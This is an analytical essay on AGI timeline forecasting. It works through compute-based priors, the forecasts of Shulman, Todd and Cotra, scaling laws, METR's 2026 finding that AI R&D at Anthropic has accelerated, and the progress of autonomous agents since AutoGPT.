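Under the log-uniform prior, the chance of reaching AGI in a given year is the number of orders of magnitude that compute gains that year divided by the number left below the ceiling. At 10<sup>27</sup>, with eight orders left, growth of 0.6 orders a year (roughly fourfold) gives 0.6/8, or 7.5%, and growth of 0.2 orders a year (roughly 60%) gives 2.5%. Both growth rates are illustrative. If growth stays constant, the yearly chance rises over time, because each year's progress is a larger share of what remains. At 0.6 orders a year, it reaches 12% after five years without AGI.

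The actual growth rate depends on which quantity the forecaster tracks. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, or 0.7 orders of magnitude, which gives a yearly chance of nearly 9%. The combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown more slowly since 2024, at 2.5-fold a year, or 0.4 orders of magnitude, which gives 5%. The starting point of 10<sup>27</sup> is a round number. The largest training run Epoch AI lists is Grok 4, at about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and companies may have done larger runs without publishing the figures.

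Training runs can't outgrow the supply of chips forever. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, total compute capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. Training runs can grow faster than that only if they last longer or use a larger share of the world's chips, and both have limits. Epoch AI estimates that the length of frontier runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020 and that runs longer than about nine months don't make economic sense. On current trends, developers will reach that limit around 2027. They could then use more chips instead, but longer runs have accounted for about a third of all scaling since 2018.

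A forecaster who defines difficulty in effective compute must also count better algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that these raise efficiency between twofold and fiftyfold a year. Combined with fivefold growth in training compute, effective compute grows by 1.0 to 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, and the yearly chance of AGI becomes 12.5% to 30%. At the top rate, effective compute would cover all eight remaining orders of magnitude in just over three years. Few people are that sure of AGI by 2030, so a forecaster who gets this result should check whether they meant the ceiling of 10<sup>35</sup> to apply to effective compute.

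### Shulman's argument for a high yearly chance

Carl Shulman, then a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made this kind of argument in *Carl Shulman (Pt 1)*, a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. His first premise is a vague prior. In the 2000s, he would have spread his belief over a range of computation levels at which AGI might arrive, such as the equivalent of 10<sup>25</sup>, 10<sup>30</sup> or 10<sup>35</sup> operations. He gives these figures as examples, not hard limits, so a fixed range from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup> simplifies his view.

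Shulman bases his limits on biology. At the low end, he thinks AGI probably needs more computation than a fruit fly uses in a minute, an amount he compares to what researchers had in the field's early days. Calculators are a possible counterexample, since they do arithmetic with a tiny fraction of a brain's computation. Shulman replies that arithmetic suits machines that carry out fast, reliable steps one after another. He doubts that engineers could beat biology by nearly as much at general intelligence.

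At the high end, he finds it very implausible that people would have to repeat evolution by brute force. Even a crude imitation of evolution could avoid much of its waste. Developers can select for intelligence the whole time, and they don't have to try the same fatal mutation a billion times. They also train networks by gradient descent, which calculates how to adjust every connection to reduce the network's errors. And they can keep what a network has learned instead of compressing it into DNA each generation.

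The next premise is that AI research is crossing this range unusually fast. Shulman cites Epoch AI data in which the compute used for machine learning grew by perhaps 24 orders of magnitude after 1952. A little over half of that growth came before 2010 and the rest in the next 13 years, so the average pace rose from a little over 0.2 orders of magnitude a year to nearly 0.9, in line with his statement that it had quadrupled.

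Shulman expected this growth to cover about half of the remaining orders of magnitude over roughly the next ten years. A uniform prior over those orders of magnitude puts half its probability on the first half. So if people ever build AGI, there is about an even chance that they do so during this period, which therefore has "a very elevated chance of AI per year".

The argument also implies that a long history of failure is only weak evidence against AGI arriving soon. Most of the 24 orders of magnitude lie below any difficulty that Shulman took seriously, so nobody should have expected success at those levels. Davidson's calendar-year method treats every year since 1956 as a real chance of success, which is the main reason its forecasts are lower.

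None of these premises is about what AI systems can do. Shulman treats their rapid gains in capability as separate support. But in 2005 he saw nothing that looked close to AGI, so he would have lowered his probability of AGI in the next five or ten years. A forecaster using Davidson's framework can make the same kind of adjustment, for example if they believe AGI is at least six years away.

The years since 2023 are a very weak test of the argument. GPT-4 came out that year and used about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, according to *Will we have AGI by 2030?*, an article by Benjamin Todd that the careers organisation 80,000 Hours updated in October 2026. The largest known run is 1.4 orders of magnitude above that, out of the 9.7 between GPT-4 and a ceiling of 10<sup>35</sup>. The prior gave AGI a 14% chance of appearing over that stretch, so its absence was the likely outcome under the argument.

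### What follows if growth slows around 2030

If fast growth makes the yearly chance of reaching AGI high, slower growth should lower it. Todd uses this to argue that AI companies will probably either reach AGI by around 2030 or see progress slow significantly. He defines AGI as a system that can do almost all cognitive tasks better than humans. The turning point in his argument comes somewhat earlier, when AI can do enough research to keep progress going. If AI hasn't reached that point by 2028–2032, he expects the yearly chance of reaching it to fall substantially.

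Several physical limits could slow the growth of AI computing power. AI chips already take up around half of the most advanced production at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes the leading ones. After one more doubling, growth would depend on how fast TSMC can build new factories, which need lithography machines from a single Dutch supplier, ASML. Todd thinks that ASML at full capacity might allow world chip production to grow by only 20% a year from 2029. With chips improving by 30% a year, compute for training would then grow by roughly 50% a year, or about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year. Electricity is another limit. AI chips could use at least 4% of American electricity by 2028, and a further tenfold expansion would take at least 40%.

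Research also faces a limit, because each discovery makes the next one harder. OpenAI grew from about 300 employees in 2021 to about 3,000 in March 2025, and Todd expects the supply of talented researchers to tighten in the early 2030s. If compute and the research workforce both grow more slowly, he estimates that two years' worth of progress could take five to seven years.

The log-uniform example shows roughly how large this effect is. If compute starts at 10<sup>27</sup> and grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year from 2027 to 2030, then by 0.2 a year, the chance of AGI in the first four years is 2.4/8, or 30%. The chance of AGI in a given year, if it hasn't arrived before then, drops from almost 10% in 2030 to less than 4% in 2031. The decade from 2031 to 2040 adds only another 25 percentage points, and the remaining 45% lies after 2040.

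Todd's claim that one of two things will happen leaves open how likely each is. In this example, a slowdown without AGI is more than twice as likely as AGI by 2030. Todd gives rough odds of 40% to transformative AI within the next few years, 30% to slower progress that still reaches it before 2036, and 30% to everything else. He adds that these figures can easily move by 25 percentage points from day to day. His odds also reflect how quickly AI capabilities have improved, which the compute calculation omits.

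A third possibility is that AI falls short of AGI but earns enough to pay for continued growth. Todd notes that electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI models, so companies could pay two or three times as much for it. TSMC spent $150 billion on new capacity over five years, and trillions of dollars in AI revenue could pay for much more. Some slowing may come earlier. Epoch AI calculates that if OpenAI has 12 gigawatts of data centres by the end of 2027, its capacity will have grown 2.5-fold a year, down from threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. That is still far faster than 50% a year.

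### How much the ceiling matters

The yearly chance of reaching AGI depends on the ceiling as much as the chance per order of magnitude does. At 10<sup>27</sup>, with growth of 0.6 orders of magnitude a year, it is 12% if the ceiling is 10<sup>32</sup> but 4.3% if the ceiling is 10<sup>41</sup>, Cotra's figure for evolution. Shulman offers good reasons to think people can do better than evolution, but he doesn't calculate how many orders of magnitude their shortcuts save.

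A forecaster who can't choose a ceiling can spread belief over several. Suppose they give equal weight to three boxes that all start at 10<sup>25</sup> and end at 10<sup>30</sup>, 10<sup>35</sup> and 10<sup>41</sup>. Failure shortens every box and shifts weight towards the longer ones, under which failure was more likely. At 10<sup>27</sup>, the weights have moved from a third each to 26%, 35% and 38%, and the next order of magnitude has a 16% chance of bringing AGI. That chance rises to 23% for the order of magnitude just below 10<sup>30</sup>. If AGI still hasn't arrived by then, the shortest box is ruled out and the chance for the next order of magnitude falls to 14%. The forecaster would therefore become less optimistic after 10<sup>30</sup> even if compute kept growing at the same speed.

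A Pareto distribution has no ceiling, and with α at 0.06 it gives a yearly chance of 8%, almost the same as the box that ends at 10<sup>35</sup>. This is only limited reassurance, because α was chosen to match that box's median. The comparison between fast and slow growth is more robust, because at any given level of compute and for any ceiling, cutting growth from 0.6 to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year cuts the yearly chance to a third. The claim that AGI is unusually likely now therefore needs weaker assumptions than any particular percentage does.

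### Whether compute is the right measure

The calculation would be misleading if AGI depends mainly on something other than compute. If AGI needs a few new ideas that arrive at a pace largely unrelated to the size of training runs, then increasing compute by several orders of magnitude brings it hardly any closer.

One reply is that more compute helps researchers find better algorithms by allowing more experiments, as Shulman points out. He also accepts that the contributions of compute and algorithms are hard to separate, since some improvements that look like better software only appear in large training runs. Other inputs are growing too, though more slowly. Todd reports that the number of machine learning papers published each year has roughly doubled every two years, or 0.15 orders of magnitude a year. On a log-uniform prior over research effort, this growth would still raise the yearly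 chance of AGI, but by much less than growth in compute does.

Another reply is to use several measures at once and shift weight away from those that made the failure less likely, as Davidson does in his most sophisticated analysis for Open Philanthropy. In a simplified version, a forecaster gives 50% weight to the compute box and 50% to a calendar-year prior with about a 0.3% chance of AGI each year. The combined chance for the next year is about 4%. Suppose compute then grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year for a decade and AGI doesn't arrive. That outcome had a 25% chance under the compute view and a 97% chance under the calendar view, so the weight on compute falls from 50% to about 20%.

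One more year without AGI would lower the weight on compute only slightly, from 50% to about 48%, so for several years the forecast would depend mostly on the weight the forecaster gave compute at the start.

### A hard problem or a bad approach

The update also assumes that a failure at z rules out every difficulty below z. But people could fail because their method can't work, even if a different method would succeed with the same resources. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models this ambiguity and mentions AGI as an example. Someone trying to build AGI may not know which type of model to use or the scale at which general intelligence would appear.

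In Wu's model, a person can pay to think of new approaches and divides effort among the ones they have. Each approach is valid with probability ν, independently of the others, and a flawed approach never succeeds. The whole problem is either easy or hard. On a valid approach, success arrives at random at a rate λ<sub>E</sub> if the problem is easy and a lower rate λ<sub>H</sub> if it is hard. Difficulty here is the speed at which a good approach pays off, and not a fixed amount of resources. The chance that K units of effort on one approach produce nothing is

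$$S_\theta(K) = 1 - \nu + \nu e^{-\lambda_\theta K}$$

where θ stands for easy or hard. If δ is the initial probability that the problem is hard, then after K units of failed effort on each of N approaches it becomes

$$\frac{\delta\,S_H(K)^N}{\delta\,S_H(K)^N + (1-\delta)\,S_E(K)^N}$$

One of Wu's examples uses ν = 0.75, δ = 0.5, λ<sub>E</sub> = 2 and λ<sub>H</sub> = 1. For a single approach, these values give the following beliefs.

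| Effort without success | Problem is hard | Approach is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 75% |
| 1 | 60% | 43% |
| 2 | 57% | 19% |
| 3 | 53% | 7% |
| 5 | 50% | 1% |

At first, failure makes the problem look harder. As failure continues, a flawed approach becomes the more likely explanation, and effort on a flawed approach provides no evidence about how hard the problem is. A forecaster's confidence that the problem is hard therefore returns to its initial level.

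The probability that the problem is hard also depends on how people spread their effort. In the same example, it is 57% after 2.12 units of failed effort on one approach, but 69% if the same effort is split equally between two approaches, because two independent approaches are less likely to both be flawed than a single approach is to be flawed.

This affects which approach researchers should work on next. Wu shows that if they knew the difficulty, they would work through the approaches one at a time and never return to an old one. When the difficulty is unknown, the failure of a second approach makes the problem look harder, so the failure of the first becomes weaker evidence against that approach. In the example, the best plan is to spend 1.06 units of time on the first approach and as long on the second, then to work on both before looking for a third. The history of neural networks loosely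 resembles this pattern. Todd describes deep learning as the result of combining ideas from the 1970s and 1980s with much more data and computing power. But cheaper computing is a simpler explanation for that revival than the failure of rival methods.

Most of the recent growth in training compute has gone into one broad family of methods, large neural networks. If these fall short of AGI, Wu's model suggests that their failure would be weaker evidence about how hard AGI is than the failure of an equal effort spread over unrelated methods. The size of the difference depends on whether other methods would share the same flaws, a possibility that Wu's basic model leaves out by treating approaches as independent.

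The compute calculation can allow for this by including the probability that current methods can produce AGI at all, set here at 50%. It also assumes that any method that works needs the same compute, D. Under the log-uniform prior from 10<sup>25</sup> to 10<sup>35</sup>, failure at 10<sup>27</sup> lowers that 50% only to 44%. The chance that current methods reach AGI in the next order of magnitude is then 5.6% instead of 12.5%, or 3.3% a year if compute grows by 0.6 orders of magnitude a year. But the chance that D is below 10<sup>27</sup> is now 11% instead of zero. If D is in that range, a better method could produce AGI without a larger training run.

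## Progress from scaling as evidence about difficulty

In the last calculation, the chance that current methods can produce AGI stayed close to 50% after AGI failed to appear. The results of the training runs can change it more, but only where the competing views predicted different results. Models have improved quickly since 2020. Some of that improvement was likely on almost any view of how hard AGI is, and forecasters disagree about what caused the rest.

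### Two views and what they predicted

On one view, developers can reach AGI by scaling up today's kind of neural network with more compute and data, along with ordinary engineering improvements. On the other, AGI needs at least one major new idea that larger training runs won't supply. In 2020, Cotra favoured the first view, giving an 80% probability to the claim that 2020 methods, with a large but not astronomical amount of compute, would produce transformative AI.

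Both views predict that larger models will get better at predicting text. The scaling view also predicts that new abilities will keep appearing without long stalls. The new-ideas view predicts a stall at some point, but its supporters can disagree about when. It should come early if the missing idea matters for everyday tasks, but if the idea matters only for original research, models could improve for years before anyone noticed a stall.

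This timing determines how much steady progress should raise confidence in scaling. Suppose a forecaster starts with Cotra's 80% probability that scaling is enough. If it is enough, the forecaster expects no stall, and if it isn't, they put the chance of a stall at 25% in each two-year period. Two years without a stall would raise the 80% to 84%, and six years would raise it to 90%. If the chance of a stall were only 5% per period, six years would raise the 80% only to 82%. Cotra reasoned in much the same way in 2022, when she became modestly more confident in scaling because deep learning could have stalled over the previous two years and didn't.

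Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, make it harder to tell whether progress comes from scaling or from new ideas. Epoch AI found that progress sped up on three of four measures around the time these models appeared. The fourth, an index built from a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools, showed no change. Within the same few months, developers used more computation to run their models, relied more on reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), and had models produce reasoning text. These changes can be described as more compute used in a new place or as a new idea that worked.

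A forecaster can avoid this dispute by splitting the new-ideas view into two versions. In the first, ordinary research finds the kind of ideas AGI needs every few years, while in the second, finding them could take decades. Reasoning models are evidence for the first version over the second. If the first is right, the forecast for AGI is close to the scaling view's, even though scaling alone isn't enough.

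### What scaling laws predict

The most dependable predictions about larger models concern their error in predicting text. Li and Liu (2026), in *Meta Models*, trace this work to Kaplan and colleagues in 2020 and Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, who connected the error to the size of the model and the amount of training data. The 2022 formula can be written as

$$L = L_0 + \frac{c_1}{N^{a}} + \frac{c_2}{T^{b}}$$

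where L is the error, N is the number of adjustable values in the network and T is the amount of training text. L<sub>0</sub> is the error that would remain however far developers scaled, and the other symbols are constants that researchers fit to past runs. If a is 0.3, for example, making the network ten times as large halves the middle term.

Cotra's 2020 report relied on the earlier paper's results and assumed that training data should grow in proportion to N<sup>0.8</sup>, where N is the network's size. The 2022 results, usually called Chinchilla, implied that it should grow in proportion to N, so a network 100 times as large would need 100 times as much data instead of about 40 times.

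Neither formula gives the error at which a model becomes able to do a particular job. The error is an average over all the text in a test, and a valuable skill may affect very little of that text. Suppose a skill matters for one word in 10,000, and mastering it lowers the error on that word by 5 nats (the unit of error). The average then falls by 0.0005 nats. One of Li and Liu's better forecasts of a large training run was off by about 0.02 nats, which is 40 times as much. Someone could therefore predict the overall error accurately without knowing whether the model had the skill.

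Forecasting benchmark scores directly is possible but less reliable. Li and Liu used records of small models to predict average accuracy on ten benchmarks for models with 750 million and one billion adjustable values. Their predictions missed by 1.6 percentage points on average, and those for the billion-value models were on average 2.4 points too low, so the error grew as the forecast moved further from the data. There is no such record for AGI. When a new model's text-prediction error follows the formula, a forecaster learns that scaling still works as expected, which both views had predicted.

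### Cotra's 2022 revision

In 2020, Cotra gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2036 and a median date of about 2050. Two years later she gave it 35% by 2036 and a median of about 2040. Her odds for 2036 roughly tripled:

$$\frac{0.35/0.65}{0.15/0.85} \approx 3.05$$

Cotra's odds for 2050 rose by a factor of only 1.5, from 50% to 60%. A factor of three would be quite strong evidence if it came from watching AI systems, but she attributed it to both new observations and further thought. Most of the changes she considered important came from the thinking.

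| What she changed | Effect on the forecast | Size or reason |
|---|---|---|
| The bar for transformative AI | Earlier | Automating most AI research is enough; automating almost all remote work is unnecessary |
| The need to learn new skills efficiently | Earlier | Early systems may not need expensive training for it |
| Weight on simply scaling up language models | Earlier | About 1 second of experience per training example, against an average of 32 |
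| Computation per dollar in 2020 | Earlier | Nearly ten times her first estimate |
| Growth in spending and research | Earlier | Useful AI attracts investment and helps with research |
| Training data | Later | Data grows in proportion to N, not N<sup>0.8</sup> |
| Commercial use of language models | Later | Fewer useful products than she had expected |

The lower bar mattered most. Cotra had imagined AI automating science in general, which would then speed up technology. She came to think that automating AI research alone would have almost the same effect. If human researchers were ten years from building an AI scientist, and AI systems already made them ten times as fast, they would need only one year. Automating one field should also take a smaller model than automating all of them. Changing the milestone didn't require any new results from AI, and it means her 2020 and 2022 figures are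 forecasts of slightly different events.

The change from 32 seconds to 1 second of experience per training example lowers the compute needed by a factor of 32, or 1.5 orders of magnitude, all else equal. The correction to computation per dollar was almost one order of magnitude. In her model, the price of computation halved about every two and a half years, so this mistake was equivalent to about eight years of falling prices.

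Observations of actual models played a smaller part. Progress on some benchmarks was faster than forecasters had predicted, and Cotra treated this as evidence for earlier dates. But her method started from estimates of the brain's computation and gave few predictions about what models would do in the next two years, so she had no clear likelihoods to compare and was unsure how much to update.

One reader of the revision asked why Chinchilla should push the date back when it had shown developers a more efficient way to train. Cotra had fixed the size of the model, using the brain as a guide, so a rule that called for more data made training more expensive. A forecaster who had fixed a target level of error would instead conclude that training had become cheaper. The reader thought this more common-sense conclusion should win unless the brain comparison deserved a great deal of trust. This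 is a weakness in the forecasting model, because a forecaster shouldn't need to trust a biological analogy to decide whether better training methods bring AI closer.

Another reader doubted that automating researchers would speed up AI as much as Cotra thought, because the benchmark results that had impressed her came mostly from simple methods with enormous amounts of compute. This suggested that the bottleneck was compute rather than people. A third reader thought automated research would find small improvements to existing methods but not necessarily a new kind of learning algorithm.

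The shape of the forecast also drew objections. It implied about a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2026, only another 5 percentage points by 2030 and then 20 more by 2036. The increase slowed sharply after 2040, with just a 20% chance in the following decade if transformative AI hadn't arrived by then. Cotra replied that spending on AI was growing at a pace that couldn't last, so the yearly chance should rise and then fall. A reader agreed that growth would slow at some point, but argued that uncertainty about when should make the drop more gradual. Cotra had a weaker explanation for the small increase between 2026 and 2030, which was probably due more to the difficulty of producing consistent round numbers than to anything about AI.

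She later moved the dates earlier again. One update implies a 25% chance by 2028 and a median of 2031 or 2032, whereas her 2020 model had given about 5% by 2028 and 9% to 11% by 2031 or 2032. The comparison is inexact because the two forecasts date different events. The later forecast concerns a weaker milestone, which makes the change look larger than it was. The 2020 model estimated when someone could afford the training run, which would be before anyone had completed it, and this makes the change look smaller.

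### Updating a forecast during a training run

Forecasts of transformative AI take years to check, but a training run offers a much quicker test of whether new observations improve a forecast. Li and Liu ran such a test with TabPFN, a model trained on artificial tables of numbers to fill in missing values. They gave it records of 81 past training runs and had it predict the text-prediction error of seven larger ones, which used between 10<sup>21</sup> and 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Then they added the early measurements from each new run and had TabPFN predict the rest of that run's error curve again. TabPFN itself didn't change between the two rounds. Its first predictions were based on other runs, and the early measurements were then used to revise them.

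| Share of the run observed | Average error, past runs only | Average error with early part added | Reduction | Runs with a better forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.058 | 0.025 | 56% | 4 of 7 |
| 50% | 0.054 | 0.031 | 43% | 3 of 7 |
| 80% | 0.063 | 0.039 | 38% | 4 of 7 |

The averages improved because the gains on some runs were much larger than the losses on others. With half of the run observed, most forecasts got worse. Each row scores a different remaining part of the curve, so the falling percentages don't mean that later data was less useful.

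The method of updating also affected accuracy. XGBoost, a standard statistical tool, had average errors of 0.024, 0.020 and 0.018 when given the same past runs and early measurements. Its error fell as more of the run became available, while TabPFN's rose. A forecaster with good evidence can therefore still predict poorly by using the wrong method to update on it.

Li and Liu also made a forecast before the results were known. The Marin Hero Run is a public training run for a model with about 535 billion adjustable values. On 25 August 2026, with less than 4% of training complete, they froze a TabPFN prediction based on four smaller runs and five early measurements from the run itself. Over the next 14 measurements, it was off by 0.022 nats on average, compared with 0.058 for the project's official scaling law. It did better only because it used the five early measurements, which the official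 law didn't have. Without them, TabPFN would have been off by 0.079. Li and Liu settled the scoring rules after the first two results had arrived, and the comparison stopped at about 15% of training.

Forecasting AGI is much harder, because forecasters have no set of 81 completed attempts to learn from and don't know what share of the way to AGI they have already observed. If early data made roughly half of the forecasts worse even when both kinds of information were available, a single revision to an AGI forecast could easily move it away from the truth.

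### Faster progress in 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale, so forecasters can compare models that were tested on different benchmarks. Nobody knows what score would correspond to AGI, so the index measures how fast models are improving but not how far they are from AGI.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, has found evidence that progress has sped up. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen of its employees. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR wouldn't be surprised if the true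 speedup were closer to 1.3 or 3 times.

The main public measurement, which uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index, showed that scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

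Public releases alone are weaker evidence. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they also fit a single jump when Claude Mythos was released, with no other change in pace. Adding recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and, in his view, ruled out the single jump.

Outsiders can check only part of this. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and METR says much of it had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models. An outside forecaster therefore has to estimate how likely METR was to reach this conclusion if progress had doubled and if it hadn't, which depends on METR's judgement as well as on Anthropic's models.

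How much the finding should change someone's forecast also depends on what they expected. In *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025), AI experts gave a median 20% chance that the growth of effective compute would triple by 2029. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, gave 8%. A doubling on a benchmark index doesn't count as such a tripling, but it makes one more likely. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3. Mowshowitz had already expected much of the acceleration and changed his forecast only slightly.

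A year earlier, by contrast, the evidence had suggested longer timelines. After the release of GPT-5, Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) roughly halved the estimated probability that AI would fully automate AI research within three years.

### Three explanations for faster progress

Progress may have sped up because AI is easier to build than forecasters thought, so that each unit of effort achieves more. Developers may also have spent more, and AI may be doing part of the research. All three can be true at once, but they imply very different futures. If a milestone is six years away at the old pace and progress is now twice as fast, it will take three years if the new pace lasts.

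| Main cause | Pace from now on | Time to the milestone |
|---|---|---|
| AI is easier than thought | Stays at twice the old pace | 3 years |
| Developers spent more | Returns to the old pace after one year | 5 years |
| AI speeds up research | Doubles again every year | 2 years |

These simplified examples show why a forecaster can't just extend the latest trend. Forecasters also risk counting the same evidence twice if they lower the estimated difficulty because progress is fast, and then add a separate speed-up from AI research. If AI is doing some of the research, developers may be working faster while the amount of work left before AGI is the same as before.

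Higher spending is a plausible explanation for the faster progress. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in the part of 2026 he covers. More revenue pays for more compute. If that explains the faster progress, the acceleration should fade when companies can no longer increase their compute purchases so quickly. *METR Time Horizons* forecasts that this limit on purchases will arrive after 2030, unless AGI arrives first.

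METR is confident, though, that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration at Anthropic. Suppose a forecaster initially gives the three explanations equal probability, and thinks this finding had a likelihood of 0.8 if AI is easier to build than thought, 0.2 if higher spending is the cause and 0.9 if AI is speeding up research. The probabilities become 42%, 11% and 47%. Spending keeps some probability because money also buys staff, data and compute for experiments. The finding barely separates the other two explanations because it was almost equally likely under both.

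METR relies more on judgement to separate them. It guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI causes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If that is a share of the extra speed, progress without AI's help would be about 1.2 times the old rate instead of 1.9. METR thinks other factors probably contributed to the initial acceleration in late 2025. It also reports that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless finds it plausible that the company's models had crossed an early warning threshold by July.

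Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to double the overall pace. She now works at METR but took no part in the assessment. Better algorithms and more compute both raise effective compute. If compute supplied a share s of the old growth rate and hasn't sped up, doubling the total requires algorithms to improve faster by a factor of

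$$k = \frac{2-s}{1-s}$$

which is 2.5 if s is one third and 3 if it is one half. This matches Cotra's range of about 2.5 to 3, which she widens to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally and the compute is fixed, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so researchers need to become k² times as productive, or roughly 4 to 9 times. Cotra raises this to about 10 because each discovery makes the next one harder. Anthropic staff informally reported a similar figure, about 12.

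The agreement is less impressive because the calculation is so sensitive. If s is one half, an overall speed-up of 1.3 requires researchers to be only 2.6 times as productive, while a speed-up of 3 requires them to be 25 times as productive. Both are within METR's range, before any allowance for harder discoveries. Informal reports are also weak support, because people may count time saved on tasks that contribute little to progress.

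Cotra considers the METR assessment the most important update about AI risk in the last couple of years. If AI's acceleration of research compounds, she argues, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year, much sooner than most outside researchers have projected. But AI could double the pace of research without accelerating it further, if harder discoveries use up the gains from each improvement.

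*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the conditions under which accelerating AI progress would sustain itself with no growth in compute or human staff. AI has to take over more research tasks, since the tasks it can't do would otherwise hold back the rest. It also has to get more done with each unit of compute, or a fixed supply of chips would be spread too thinly over those tasks. Tadepalli measures each kind of progress by its return, and both returns must exceed 1. A return of 1 on efficiency, for instance, means that doubling all the research done so far doubles the automated labour that the same chips supply.

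His central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of his simulations. That figure may be too high, because the model leaves out shortages of compute for training and experiments, which could stop an acceleration. The model is more useful for deciding what to measure, since knowing the rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, while knowing all the other inputs together would remove 24%. The acceleration sustained itself in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

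## Autonomous agents as evidence about difficulty

AI can take over AI research only if agents can finish long pieces of work by themselves, and in 2023 they could finish very little. The best-known agent that year was AutoGPT, an open-source program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop. A user set a goal, and GPT-4 proposed a step. The program carried it out with tools such as a web browser, then gave GPT-4 the result and prompted it for the next step. AutoGPT mostly failed at ambitious tasks, and forecasters disagreed about what this implied for the difficulty of AGI.

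### Two explanations for AutoGPT's failure

One explanation was that agency itself is hard. Predicting text might not teach a model to plan, keep track of its progress or recover from mistakes, so someone would have to invent a way to supply these abilities. If so, later models would answer questions much better than GPT-4 but do little better when run in a loop as agents.

The other explanation was that GPT-4 made too many mistakes. Suppose a task takes n steps in a row, each step succeeds with probability p, and the agent can't repair a mistake. Its chance of finishing is p<sup>n</sup>. For a 20-step task, that is 36% if p is 0.95 and 82% if p is 0.99. The agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 14 steps if p is 0.95, 69 steps if p is 0.99, and 693 steps if p is 0.999. If this explanation is right, modest improvements in the model would let much the same loop complete far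 longer tasks.

*Some of my predictable updates on AI*, a list of forecasts from October 2023, called AutoGPT "pretty bad" but said it had plenty of room for improvement. A commenter suggested that turning a language model into a coherent agent might take as much engineering as building an operating system. That engineering wouldn't matter much if scaling alone reached AGI, but otherwise it could become more important than scaling.

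### Scoring the forecasts of 2023

The October 2023 list also set out how its author planned to update. The author thought that by the end of 2024 agents might be running social media accounts or selling consulting services with a lot of human help. Really good agents in 2024 would make the author somewhat more confident in short timelines. Agents still as bad as AutoGPT would lengthen the author's timelines only slightly, because a lack of agents in 2024 isn't much evidence about models one or two generations later.

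Forecasters can reasonably plan a smaller update for the absence of agents than for their arrival. Suppose the chance of good agents by the end of 2024 was 20% if AGI is easy to build and 10% if it is hard. Their arrival would double the odds that AGI is easy, while their absence would multiply those odds by 0.8/0.9, or about 0.89.

The actual result fell between the two outcomes. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that GPT-4 had an even chance of completing software tasks that take a person just under four minutes. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, the figure was five or six minutes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached about an hour, but it came out in early 2025, just after the deadline. A forecaster who applied the planned update strictly might have lengthened their timelines weeks before a large improvement.

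Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, discussed AI timelines in late 2023 with Cotra and Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI. Kokotajlo described a scenario in stages so that each of them could say how they would update if events followed it. In the fourth stage, set in the third quarter of 2025, millions of people treat an agent as a coworker, and some claim that it has doubled the productivity of researchers at leading AI companies. In the fifth, set in early 2026, the next model does nearly all of its developer's research. The scenario has superintelligence arriving in the third quarter of 2026.

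If the fourth stage came true, Kokotajlo would put the chance of AGI within about two and a half years at 90%, Cotra at 75% and Erdil at 30%. Erdil would have started from 6%, so he was treating the fourth stage as evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 6.7.

Looking back in 2026, Kokotajlo thought the world had roughly reached the fourth stage, a few months late. Erdil had not moved to 30%. He couldn't remember how he had pictured the stage, but suspected he had meant something more impressive. He placed events at about the 75th to 80th percentile of what he had expected, and would have needed something above the 90th to update as much as he had promised. It was hard to judge whether the stage had been reached, partly because the description fitted programmers, who used agents heavily, much better than everyone else, and nobody had specified in advance how much of it had to come true.

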